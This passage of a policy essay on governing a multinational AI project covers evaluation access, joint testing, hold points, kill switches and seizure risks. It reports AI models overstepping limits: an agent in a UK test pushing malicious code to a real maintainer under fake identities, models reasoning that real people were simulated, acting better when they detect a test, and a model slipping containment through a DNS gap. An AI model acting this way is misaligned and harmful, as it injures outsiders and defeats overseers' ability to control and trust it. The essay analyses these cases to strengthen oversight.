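| Training records, staff and unreleased models | Whether the builder trained on the tests, left out bad results or is already using a stronger model | Whatever nobody recorded or thought to ask about |

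Stephen Casper and colleagues concluded in 2024 that many rigorous audits require more access than asking a system questions and reading its answers. A 2025 standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, treats open-ended questioning as the minimum and access to a model's internals as the ideal. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under the standard, evaluators should also have enough time and computing power, and be free to choose their methods and present their results.

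*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance and links how confident auditors can be to how much access they have. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks querying several versions of a model and see a little non-public information. The second level takes months at least. Auditors interview staff, get partial access to the model's internals and can switch off all its safeguards. They also see unredacted safety cases, samples of the training logs and records of how the company divided its computing power.

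Audits of that length would delay every new model. The permanent inspectors should therefore keep the logs, records and interviews up to date all year, so that evaluators who receive a new model only need to test what has changed. Those evaluators should have the deepest level of access from the start. A private developer can refuse such access to protect its business, but that reason doesn't apply to a joint project, because the sponsors own the business.

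### Who should run the tests

The council could employ one joint evaluator, let each sponsor send its own national institute, or hire outside organisations such as METR. A joint evaluator could learn the project's systems thoroughly but, like a pooled inspectorate, it could mislead all seven sponsors at once.

Several governments already have institutes that test AI models. The best known, Britain's AI Security Institute, argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators have a capability others lack because they can bring national security information into their tests. It is probably right about weapons, where the facts that would make a test realistic are often secret. But seven institutes would be hard to schedule. If each wanted four weeks alone with a model, the last would finish after 28 weeks. If they worked at the same time on their own copies, thieves would have seven more places to steal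 the weights from. They should work in parallel on the project's computers.

All seven sponsors have paid for the model, so it helps to have it tested by outside organisations that have no government's money at stake. However, these organisations usually depend on the builder for access and sometimes for free computing. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African projects that evaluated AI, and found that groups that designed their own tests but relied on others' machines never became more than partly independent. This result follows partly from their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, and twelve cases can't establish a general rule. Even so, an evaluator that has to ask the director for computing time can't easily repeat a test that embarrassed the director.

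The founders could set aside 1 per cent of the example project's computing, about 5 million GPU hours a year, for evaluators. The joint evaluator could use most of that time for routine testing, and national institutes could use the rest for their own tests. An outside organisation should repeat a sample of the joint evaluator's work every year.

### What national institutes have tested together

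AISI and its counterparts formed an international network in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have published three joint exercises, and Adan and colleagues found no later one. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first, a pilot, in 2024. The second, in early 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), by Australia's Department of Industry.

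The third, in July 2025, was the most ambitious because it tested agents. Nine members took part, without the United States. Britain led the work on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. For fraud and leaks, the members tested two models on 156 tasks, written in English and translated into eight other languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do harm. Others were harmless requests that the agent could handle carelessly, or that led it to a file containing hostile instructions. Two other models judged each result, and people then judged it again.

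The larger agent passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. In the previous exercise, which tested only conversation, some pass rates had reached about 99 per cent, but the two exercises used different models and tasks, so the size of the drop means little. Not every failure was dangerous, because agents also failed if they refused a harmless request, and they often broke down on harmless tasks for technical reasons. With 156 tasks and a single run of each, the margin of error on a pass rate near 46 per cent is about 8 points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

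The disagreements between judges matter more for a joint project. One of the judging models differed from the human annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The models did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both were usually more lenient than the human annotators. In one case, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judging models classified the request as harmless.

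Annotators also disagreed about whether some tasks were malicious, such as sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. In unclear cases, some chose pass or fail and others marked the case as impossible to assess. A council deciding whether a 90 per cent pass mark was enough would have to resolve such questions before the tests, because afterwards each delegate would know which answer suited their government.

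The division of labour was also uneven. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Canada, which is much richer than Kenya, has no documented role in running models in any of the three exercises, so money alone doesn't explain who runs them. Only three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). In the example project, state G could easily end up translating test questions while A and B ran the model. The treaty should give every sponsor the right to run tests, even if some seldom use it.

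The network has since concentrated on the science of evaluation, as AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains. Its members have agreed on methods more easily than they might agree on verdicts. The third exercise did not name the models, and their results were not its main purpose. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, promised that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Nobody yet knows whether such institutes could agree to fail a model that their own governments had funded.

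### The UK institute's July 2026 test

Evaluators can also cause harm. In July 2026 AISI asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network, and ran the challenge 122 times. It gave the models open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' anti-hacking filters to measure the most the models could do.

In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found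 no resulting harm.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Until then nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the case with recent incidents at AI companies and concludes, "You just don't test without monitoring."

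AISI had also made the task harder than it intended. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The error only partly explains the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone because it had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. It has since tightened its network controls and begun building live monitoring. It also searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

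### Replaying the incident

AISI then replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. During a long task, software summarises the model's earlier work. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue.

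After about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the other six models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also often attacked in situations where they would say that an attack would hurt someone. A model's answers about how it would behave are therefore weak evidence for a safety case.

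Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for continuing. For example, it treated a file written for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing the task, but they lacked the information about training to confirm it. Evaluators of a joint project should be able to investigate further, since they could ask for the training records.

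To see how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 other simulated scenarios and tested eight models.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
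| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring. It mostly didn't attack because it expected to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attack. An evaluator who saw only the final scores would have rated the two models the same.

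### Who answers for the harm

The July incident did no lasting damage, so nobody had to decide who would pay for it. The Record noted that this and similar incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure. AISI had opened the internet connection and switched off the filters, but Anthropic had trained a model that deceived strangers to finish a task. AISI (2026) later wrote that test environments must prevent harm even when a model behaves unexpectedly, which makes the evaluator primarily responsible.

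Even a careful reading of the test plan would not have revealed the danger in four earlier incidents, which Anthropic found in cybersecurity tests built by a partner organisation. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

In a joint project, immunity would further complicate liability. Suppose an evaluator from state B tests the example project's model in a data centre in state A, and the model damages a hospital's computers in a country outside the project. The project would have immunity, and B could probably claim state immunity for its institute's official work. The hospital might have nobody to sue, even if everyone agreed on what had happened.

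The sponsors should agree in advance that the project will compensate the hospital first, from its insurance or a fund, without waiting to establish fault. The project would then recover the money from any sponsor whose evaluator had departed from the agreed test plan, for instance by opening a connection the plan prohibited. If everyone had followed the plan and it proved inadequate, all seven sponsors would share the cost. If the damage came to 10 million euros, A would pay 3 million and G 500,000.

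For this to work, the plan has to name who approved any internet access, who switched off which safeguards, and who is watching the run and has the power to stop it. Evaluators should have to report incidents as quickly as the builder does, and B's institute should not be the only body to investigate itself. AISI, for example, gave METR the transcripts for an independent review. The sponsors should also cap an institute's financial liability for honest mistakes, or institutes will avoid the tests that are most needed.

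### What a thousand clean tests prove

Most tests will find nothing wrong, which doesn't prove that the system is safe, though the council will be tempted to think so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports no confirmed case of research sabotage in four models. Such a result is good news, but how good depends on how many tests were run and what situations they resembled.

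If a model fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest plausible failure rate after n tests without a failure, which is roughly 3/n. After 1,000 such tests, this upper limit is about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests alone can't show that.

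Showing with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses would take about 3 million tests without a failure. If each test needed 10 GPU hours at 2 euros an hour, the computing would cost 60 million euros, which the example project could afford. Judging the results would be harder. At 15 minutes a test, people would need 750,000 hours, more than 400 years of full-time work for one person. The council would have to rely on software judges, which in the joint exercise tended to miss failures that people caught.

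Nuclear engineers face a similar problem, since American regulators want reactor designs with less than one large core meltdown expected in 10,000 years. Engineers calculate this figure from well-understood physics and the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, because they can't run a reactor for 30,000 years to check it. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model's parts combine to produce a failure, so they depend much more on testing the whole model.

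Small samples can miss even common faults. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs in July. If AISI had run it only ten times, and the runs were independent, AISI would have had about a one in ten chance of seeing nothing wrong. The runs weren't entirely independent, because one agent left public messages that agents in later runs found and used. Runs are also often less independent because their tasks are similar, so an evaluator learns less from a thousand variations on ten tasks than from a thousand different tasks.

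### When a model recognises a test

The arithmetic also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is becoming harder to defend. In the third joint exercise, the members noticed at least seven English runs in which an agent appeared to realise it was in a simulation. A year later, GPT-6 Astra said in 89 per cent of AISI's simulated scenarios that the results from its software tools were fabricated. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest how much the problem has grown.

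Test results can mislead in either direction when a model recognizes that it is in a test. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid in a real setting, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. If it concludes instead that someone is testing its conduct, it may behave better than usual. The newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 but suspected a test of their conduct far more often, so AISI could not tell how much of the improvement was real. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

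Suppose a model recognises that it is being tested in 900 of 1,000 tests, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 100 tests are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. If it passes all 100, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 per cent, or up to 30,000 failures in a million uses, rather than the 0.3 per cent it would be if all 1,000 tests counted.

Counting only the runs in which a model mentions a test may miss others in which it recognises one. Mythos 5 said it might be in a test of its conduct in 2 per cent of its runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45 per cent of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true recognition rate is uncertain. Evaluators should report both figures whenever they find no misconduct. They should also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its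 behaviour in logs of use by the project's own staff, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

Bad results deserve more weight than clean ones. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the situation wasn't real. In July, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. A builder that dismissed every such failure as play-acting would have dismissed that one too.

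### Separating measurement from management

Hastings-Woodhouse would have a team with no other duties turn these uncertain results into an estimate of risk. At each checkpoint, the team would estimate the probability of every serious outcome that could follow from continuing and forecast the risk several steps ahead. The board, the project's leaders and the safety teams would decide how to respond. An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked.

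The case for separating the people who measure a model's risks from those who decide whether to launch it is that a manager who has already decided to launch has a motive to find the risk small. Measuring a risk is supposed to be descriptive, while accepting one requires judging whether it is worth taking. The US National Research Council drew this distinction in a 1983 report, mainly about hazardous chemicals, but did not recommend fully separate staffs because it feared they would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes in AI justify going further, and suggests weekly meetings so that the two staffs keep sharing information.

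She is right to separate them, but a project with seven owners needs more separation than her design provides. A testing team inside the project could still depend on the director for pay, promotions and access to the model. The team should belong to the sponsors' inspectorate, and the council should see its estimate before hearing what the director wants to do.

Making the testing team independent doesn't give it a way to forecast an AI catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that no well-established method exists and that experts' estimates differ enormously. The team should therefore give the council the range of its members' estimates and their reasons, rather than a single average. Before each round of tests, it should also write down the results it expects. Within a year, the council would have some idea of how good the team's short-term forecasts were, but not of whether the team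 could foresee a catastrophe.

Her suggestion that the team might use the project's own models for forecasting, with the board's approval, is harder to accept, because a model that may behave differently when tested is a poor judge of its own danger. If the team wants help from AI, it should use another developer's model and check that model's forecasts against the same test results.

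## Pausing, limiting or leaving the project

A failed test keeps a hold point closed, but the sponsors also need ways to act on problems that arise between hold points or involve the director or another sponsor. The measures should range from mild to severe, because if a council can only respond by closing a 10-billion-euro project, it will tolerate a great deal before doing so. In the example project, a day with every chip and employee idle costs about 5.5 million euros.

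| Measure | Who triggers it | How fast it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on money | The council | Weeks to months | Delays, often for teams that did nothing wrong |
| Hold point | Nobody has to; work waits for the safety authority's permission | At once | Up to €5.5 million a day |
| Limits on use | The safety authority or the council | Minutes to hours | Lost income and stranded users |
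| Emergency halt | The director, the inspectors or a sponsor | Under a minute from the order | About €11 million for 48 hours |
| Replacing the director | The council | Weeks, with an acting director the same day | Resignations and lost time |
| Suspending a sponsor | The other sponsors | Hours for access, months for staff and money | The sponsor's money, parts and people |
| Withdrawal | The departing state | About a year | A gap in the budget and a change in the balance of votes |
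| Closure | Nearly all the sponsors | Months | Up to the whole investment |

Withholding money works on managers who need next year's budget, as it did when CERN's council froze 5 per cent of the laboratory's funds. But a project that has already paid for its chips can train a model for months without new money. A sponsor that lends a data centre can act much faster, because it can switch off the machines. The treaty should require such a sponsor to use the same emergency procedure as everyone else, or it will have a veto that the other sponsors lack.

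The project can limit use quickly because it runs the model on its own computers and can change permissions in minutes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates the controls for research, for use by the company's own staff and for release to customers. A council could adopt the same stages and move a model back one stage when something goes wrong. That would hurt customers who depend on the model, such as a hospital that uses it to read scans. Removing only the dangerous function is often better, for instance by blocking the model from operating other software but still letting it answer questions.

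### The regulator that stopped ITER's assembly

The fullest record of a hold point in a jointly funded project comes from ITER. France authorised the reactor by decree in 2012, and a year later its nuclear safety regulator, ASN, set hold points at key stages of construction. The third covered assembly of the tokamak, the doughnut-shaped machine at the centre of the reactor. Workers must weld together the nine sectors of its vacuum vessel. *Tokamak assembly hold point* (Perrier, 2022) explains, on behalf of ITER's safety department, that welding the first two sectors counts as irreversible.

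In March 2020, ITER first asked the regulator, ASN, for permission to begin assembly, but ASN found the design too unfinished to judge. ITER submitted a new file on 1 February 2021, which gave ASN a year to decide. A week before the deadline, ASN (2022) wrote to ITER's director-general that assembly could not begin.

Most of ASN's reasons concerned radiation and weight. ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons over its life than the design allowed for. Its radiation maps did not properly account for materials becoming radioactive under neutron bombardment, so they could not show that workers would be safe. ITER had not finished designing the shielding, and heavier shielding would put more load on the concrete slab under the machine. The slab had already come away from some of its earthquake bearings. ASN had let ITER pour the concrete in 2014 on condition that ITER later prove the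 slab could carry the finished machine, which it had not yet done.

ITER's model of the building also left out the most severe earthquake and some combinations of heat and pressure. ITER was unsure how much radioactive material an accident could release. Finally, the first two sectors of the vessel were the wrong shape at the edges, so nobody could be confident that the planned welding and weld inspection would work. ASN asked for a thorough design review, preferably with outside experts, and a complete new file. Meanwhile, it urged ITER to make no hard-to-reverse changes to the misshapen sectors.

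In ITER's public response, Perrier described hold points as a customary part of nuclear licensing and the defects as "limited", and wrote that the decision had not affected the schedule. ITER hoped to send its main answers by the middle of the year and to get permission without delay. In May 2022 its crew lowered the first module, a vessel sector with its heat shield and two magnets, into the assembly pit.

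Later that year ITER found corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes of the heat shields and had to take the module out again. "We have no other solution but to remove it", the new director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, said in World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*. In its 2022 inspections, ASN found a lack of safety culture in how ITER had handled some manufacturing faults, including the misshapen sectors.

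Workers rebuilt the edges of the sectors with added metal and replaced the pipes, and assembly restarted in September 2024, according to Barabaschi. The seventh of the nine modules went into the pit in November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), but the crew still has to weld the modules together. ITER may not start welding until the regulator, now called ASNR, gives permission, and ITER planned to apply again in 2026. The refusal has kept ITER from welding for almost five years.

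It is hard to say how much delay the regulator caused. Slides by Alain Becoulet of ITER show the date for full magnetic power slipping from 2033 to 2036, and the start of operation with deuterium and tritium, the intended fuel, from 2035 to 2039. The pandemic and the faulty parts would have caused much of that delay anyway. It is equally hard to credit ASN with stopping ITER from welding the modules before the cracked pipes were found. The cracks were not among ASN's reasons, and the second module was still months from ready in early 2022, so ITER might not have welded anything before it found them. The hold point at least ensured that the first module was still unwelded when it had to be removed.

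### What an AI project could copy

ASN could stop the work without proving that the reactor was dangerous, because the burden was on ITER to prove it safe. The stop applied only to one irreversible step, so the crew could continue with other work. An AI project has several comparable steps, such as starting a large training run, copying the weights to a new site, connecting a model to the internet, or publishing the weights.

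OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, but OpenAI would both write the documents and decide whether they were good enough. In the joint project, the safety board should decide whether work may continue, and the council should be able to overrule it after two refusals. A year would be far too long for a review, so the board might have 14 days. If it had not answered by then, the work would stay stopped.

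ITER's later history shows a risk of approving a project in stages. Since ITER could not yet write a conclusive safety case for the reactor's whole life, it proposed to write one for each phase, using what it learned in the phase before. ASN thought this suitable for an experiment but warned of the industrial risk that ITER could complete an early phase and then be unable to prove the later ones safe. AI sponsors will face the same problem, because nobody can test a model before it exists. If the example project reaches its last hold point at the end of year four, the sponsors will have spent 8 billion euros, and few delegates will want approval to be refused. Each early approval should include a statement that it does not guarantee approval of the next stage.

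### Galileo's security board

ITER's regulator belongs to the French state. Sponsors who don't trust the host with that power could look at Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system. The European Commission manages the programme, and an EU agency runs the service. A separate Security Accreditation Board decides whether the system is secure enough for satellites to be launched and the service to operate. Every member state has a representative on the board, and EU law requires the board to decide independently of the Commission and of the agency's managers. If the board refuses authorisation, the managers can't proceed.

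This structure suits a secret project with many owners, because each state can send someone cleared to see the evidence and no state has to rely on the host's regulator. Its weakness is that board members answer to the same governments that paid for the satellites. ASN's commissioners had no such stake in ITER and could keep refusing. Since most of the board's work is classified, outsiders also can't tell how often it has refused. An AI project could combine the two structures by giving each sponsor a seat on the security board and reserving the chair and several votes for experts on fixed terms.

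### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September 2026 until 1 October. An internal research model had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address directory, and gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed.

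OpenAI had tightened its rules a month before. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring tools designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they had to pause the run.

OpenAI says that its frontier training now has no live internet access and that its strongest models constantly look for holes in the containment. If monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For other emergencies, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a research model produces output, including the practice tasks used in training. The system halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output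 also stops if the system itself breaks down, as it should.

The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to halt. Under the August timetable, an hour could pass before that decision, or longer if the monitor missed the early signs. A halt also can't recall a file that the model has already sent. Still, the September pause is good evidence that a leading developer can stop its most important work for 11 days and survive. It is less informative about how governments could impose a pause, because OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when it was safe to restart.

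A council could not act this quickly. ITER's council, for example, met on 25 and 26 June 2026, so an alarm raised on 27 June would not have reached an ordinary session for months. Getting seven delegates on a call in three hours would still take about 300 times as long as 35 seconds, and some of them would then need to consult a minister.

The council therefore has to delegate in advance the power to stop the system, and keep the power to restart it. Galileo has a similar rule for threats to the EU's security. The EU's foreign policy chief can give the operators instructions before the governments have met, and the governments then confirm, change or cancel them. In the AI project, the director, the duty inspector and the sponsors' duty officers should each be able to use the switch that stops the system. The sponsors should test the switch every month, without warning the staff who operate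 it.

### How many states it should take to stop a run

If any sponsor can halt a run alone, false alarms will be frequent. If each of the seven sponsors has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly calling for a pause in any quarter, and they judge independently, the chance that none does so is 0.95^7, or 70 per cent. The project would therefore suffer a false pause in 30 per cent of quarters. Requiring two sponsors to agree reduces this to 4.4 per cent, because a sponsor that is alone in wrongly calling for a pause, which happens in 25.7 per cent of quarters (7 × 0.05 × 0.95^6), can no longer halt the run.

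Requiring a second state's signature reduces safety only slightly. If seven states each had an independent 60 per cent chance of spotting a real danger, there would be a 99.8 per cent chance that at least one spotted it and a 98.1 per cent chance that at least two did.

| States needed | False pause in a given quarter | Quarters with a false pause in five years | Chance of catching a real danger |
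|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | 6.0 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 0.9 | 98.1% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.08 | 90.4% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.004 | 71.0% |

Whether a pause should require two states depends on how much damage a missed danger would do. A 14-day pause costs up to 77 million euros, so requiring two states instead of one saves about 400 million euros over five years. If one real danger arises in that time, requiring the second state also raises the chance of missing it by 1.7 percentage points. The saving is worth that risk only if the damage would be less than about 23 billion euros. By the same reasoning, requiring a third state's signature is worthwhile only if the damage would be less than about 0.8 billion euros. A stolen or uncontrolled frontier model could plausibly do more than 23 billion euros of damage, which is an argument for letting one state stop a run.

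The sponsors can get most of the benefit of both rules by varying the length of the stop. One state could halt a run for 48 hours, and a second could extend the halt to 14 days. On the same assumptions, false alarms would cost about 125 million euros over five years, compared with about 465 million if any state could impose the full 14 days. Two days would give the first state time to show the others what had worried it. A state could still abuse the right to win a favour, so after two halts that no other state supported, it might need another state's agreement to halt a run during the next year.

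### When all seven read the same report

This arithmetic holds only if the states judge independently. In the extreme case, all seven follow one evaluator's report and are all right or all wrong together. Under either rule, the chance of a false pause is then 5 per cent and the chance of catching a real danger is only 60 per cent, the same as for a single state following that report.

The actual detection rate would lie between these two figures. If the states followed a common report half the time and judged independently the other half, the two-state rule would catch 79 per cent of real dangers (half of 60 plus half of 98.1). It would miss about one in five, eleven times the miss rate in the table.

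The seven would be prone to making the same mistake because they would share an inspectorate and rely on similar tests, which a model might recognise. Allies also consult one another, and a small state may hesitate to contradict the host. The sponsors should spend part of what they save by pooling inspections on at least one group of evaluators that uses different methods and writes its report before seeing the main one. Duty officers should also record their first judgement before they confer.

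### Dividing the weights among the sponsors

A right to halt the model is worth little if the host can ignore it, so MacAskill's design includes technical safeguards. Forethought's note proposes that the project encrypt the weights, if feasible, and distribute parts to each founding member, so that nobody can decrypt them without two-thirds of the founders. The data centres would be in several countries, half of them in the United States, and would have kill switches that every founder's leaders could use.

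Cryptographers have known how to divide a key in this way since 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the number at which a line crosses the vertical axis. If the key is 42 and the line is y = 42 + 7x, state A might receive the point (1, 49) and state B the point (2, 56). Together they can draw the line and read off 42. One point doesn't reveal the key, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. To require five states instead of two, the project would use a curve that takes five points to determine. With seven sponsors, any five could then unlock the weights, even if the other two shares were lost, and any three could keep the weights locked by withholding their shares.

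Divided keys protect a stored model much better than a running one, because a computer must decrypt the weights to use them. While the model is running, the full weights are in the memory of machines on some state's territory. Modern chips can encrypt their own memory, but researchers with physical access to the machines have repeatedly broken this protection.

Spreading the data centres across countries can increase the risk of seizure. If each site holds a complete copy, seven governments can seize the model instead of one. Spreading them reduces the risk only if each site holds just part of the model, so that answering a question requires machines in two countries. This slows the model down. If it needs 20 milliseconds to produce each word and the trip between countries adds another 20, each user receives words at half the speed. Training is harder to divide because the chips must exchange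 far more data.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) prefer a single, heavily guarded facility cut off from the internet. They suggest putting it in a neutral country such as Singapore, and mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. A small neutral host would have less to gain from seizing the model, since it would lack the chips to exploit it fully, but it would find it harder to keep out a great power that wanted the weights.

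### If the host takes the site

Suppose state A's police enter the example project's main data centre, send the foreign inspectors home and order the staff to keep working. This would breach the treaty, but no court could reverse it in time. The other six states would have to rely on what they had arranged beforehand.

A kill switch that sends a stop signal is the weakest arrangement, because the host can cut the cable first. It is better to make the chips depend on a new code every hour, produced by at least five sponsors. If the code did not arrive, the machines would erase the decrypted weights, so cutting the cable would stop the model. The host's engineers might eventually bypass the lock. An ordinary network failure could also halt the project, so it would need a backup link. Any three sponsors could stop the project by withholding their part of the code, which is more power than the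 halt rule gives them.

The six would also want an encrypted copy of the weights outside A's territory, and pledges of enough computing power to run it. Without these, a successful kill switch would leave everyone without a model, while A would still have the buildings and most of the staff. The copy gives thieves another target, but it makes seizure less attractive because A could no longer become the only owner.

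These measures would not stop a determined great power that had its own chips and could persuade the engineers to help. They are meant to make seizure slow, visible and less rewarding than staying in the project. Sponsors who think the host is likely to attempt seizure anyway should choose another host or not join.

### Replacing the director

Sponsors may prefer to remove the person they distrust and keep the project running. A dismissal is legally simple if the treaty sets a sensible voting threshold, but it can fail in practice. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days. A council could face a similar revolt, especially if it had to keep its reasons secret.

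Finding a successor also takes time. ITER's director-general, Bernard Bigot, died in May 2022, and the council appointed Barabaschi in September. That was quick for a decision by seven governments, but four months is a long time for an AI project to go without a permanent director. The council should name an acting director in advance, preferably someone the director did not choose. It should also let no work pass a hold point until the acting director has confirmed who controls the weights and the computing accounts.

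### Excluding a sponsor: CERN and Russia

Russia was never a member of CERN, but it had observer status, and Russian institutes helped build and run the Large Hadron Collider's experiments. CERN's council suspended that status within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It later decided not to renew CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia, which remained in force until 30 November 2024.

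Shortly before the break, about 500 scientists still had links to Russian institutions, and many others had already moved to institutes elsewhere to continue their work. Colleagues had to take over equipment that the Russians had looked after. CERN also had to replace about 40 million Swiss francs that Russia had promised for the collider's upgrade. The council kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow, despite Ukraine's objections. The break was slow, expensive and incomplete, even though Russia had no vote.

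ITER has not tried to expel a member. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) describes how the EU still relies on Russian expertise and technology there. Russia has supplied one of the reactor's large ring magnets and some of its heating equipment, and it is making parts for the exhaust system. The ITER agreement contains no procedure for expelling a member, and a replacement supplier would need years to learn the work.

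An AI project can't wait two and a half years to exclude a sponsor that has passed the model's weights to its army. The treaty should let the other sponsors cut off that state's access within hours, with a decision on its vote and money to follow within weeks. The treaty should treat staff from that state individually, since an engineer may be loyal to the project or even have reported the theft. No sponsor should be the only supplier of anything the project can't replace within a few months.

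Excluding a state also changes the balance of votes. If votes follow contributions and B leaves, A's share rises from 30 per cent to 37.5 per cent (30 ÷ 80). The other remaining states can then no longer reach two-thirds without A. The same happens if C or D leaves. A host that wanted a veto could get one by driving out a middle-sized sponsor, so the treaty should cap A's share of the vote until the remaining sponsors agree on new weights.

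### What a departing sponsor may keep

A state that leaves CERN can't take its share of the facilities with it. The laboratory kept its machines when Spain left in 1969, and Spain rejoined in 1983. ITER's financial terms are stricter. Members may withdraw after the agreement's first ten years but still owe their full contribution to construction, except for the host, which may not withdraw.

Britain's departure from Galileo is closer to the AI case because it involved secrets. Britain had paid about 1.2 billion pounds towards the satellites by the time it left the EU. The EU barred British companies from the most sensitive work, moved a backup security centre from England to Spain, and refused Britain full access to the encrypted signal for governments. Britain gave up on Galileo in 2018 and never recovered the money. The EU could enforce these limits because it kept the satellites and the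 codes, whereas a sponsor with a copy of an AI model could keep using it after leaving.

If departing sponsors could keep the weights, states would have an incentive to join, wait for a good model and leave. State G would have paid 300 million euros by the end of year three and would leave with the product of 6 billion euros in spending. It could then remove the safeguards, train the model further or sell it. Once one state had done so, the others would have less reason to observe their own limits.

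If a departing state lost everything, a sponsor with serious doubts about safety would find it hard to leave. The other sponsors would know this and could ignore its objections. A fair settlement would let a departing state use the model that existed when it gave notice for two or three more years, through the project's computers and under the usual limits. The state would get back any equipment it had lent, after inspectors had erased the weights. It would pay for the notice period, but if it left because it thought the next model was dangerous, that money should go to safety and security work rather than training.

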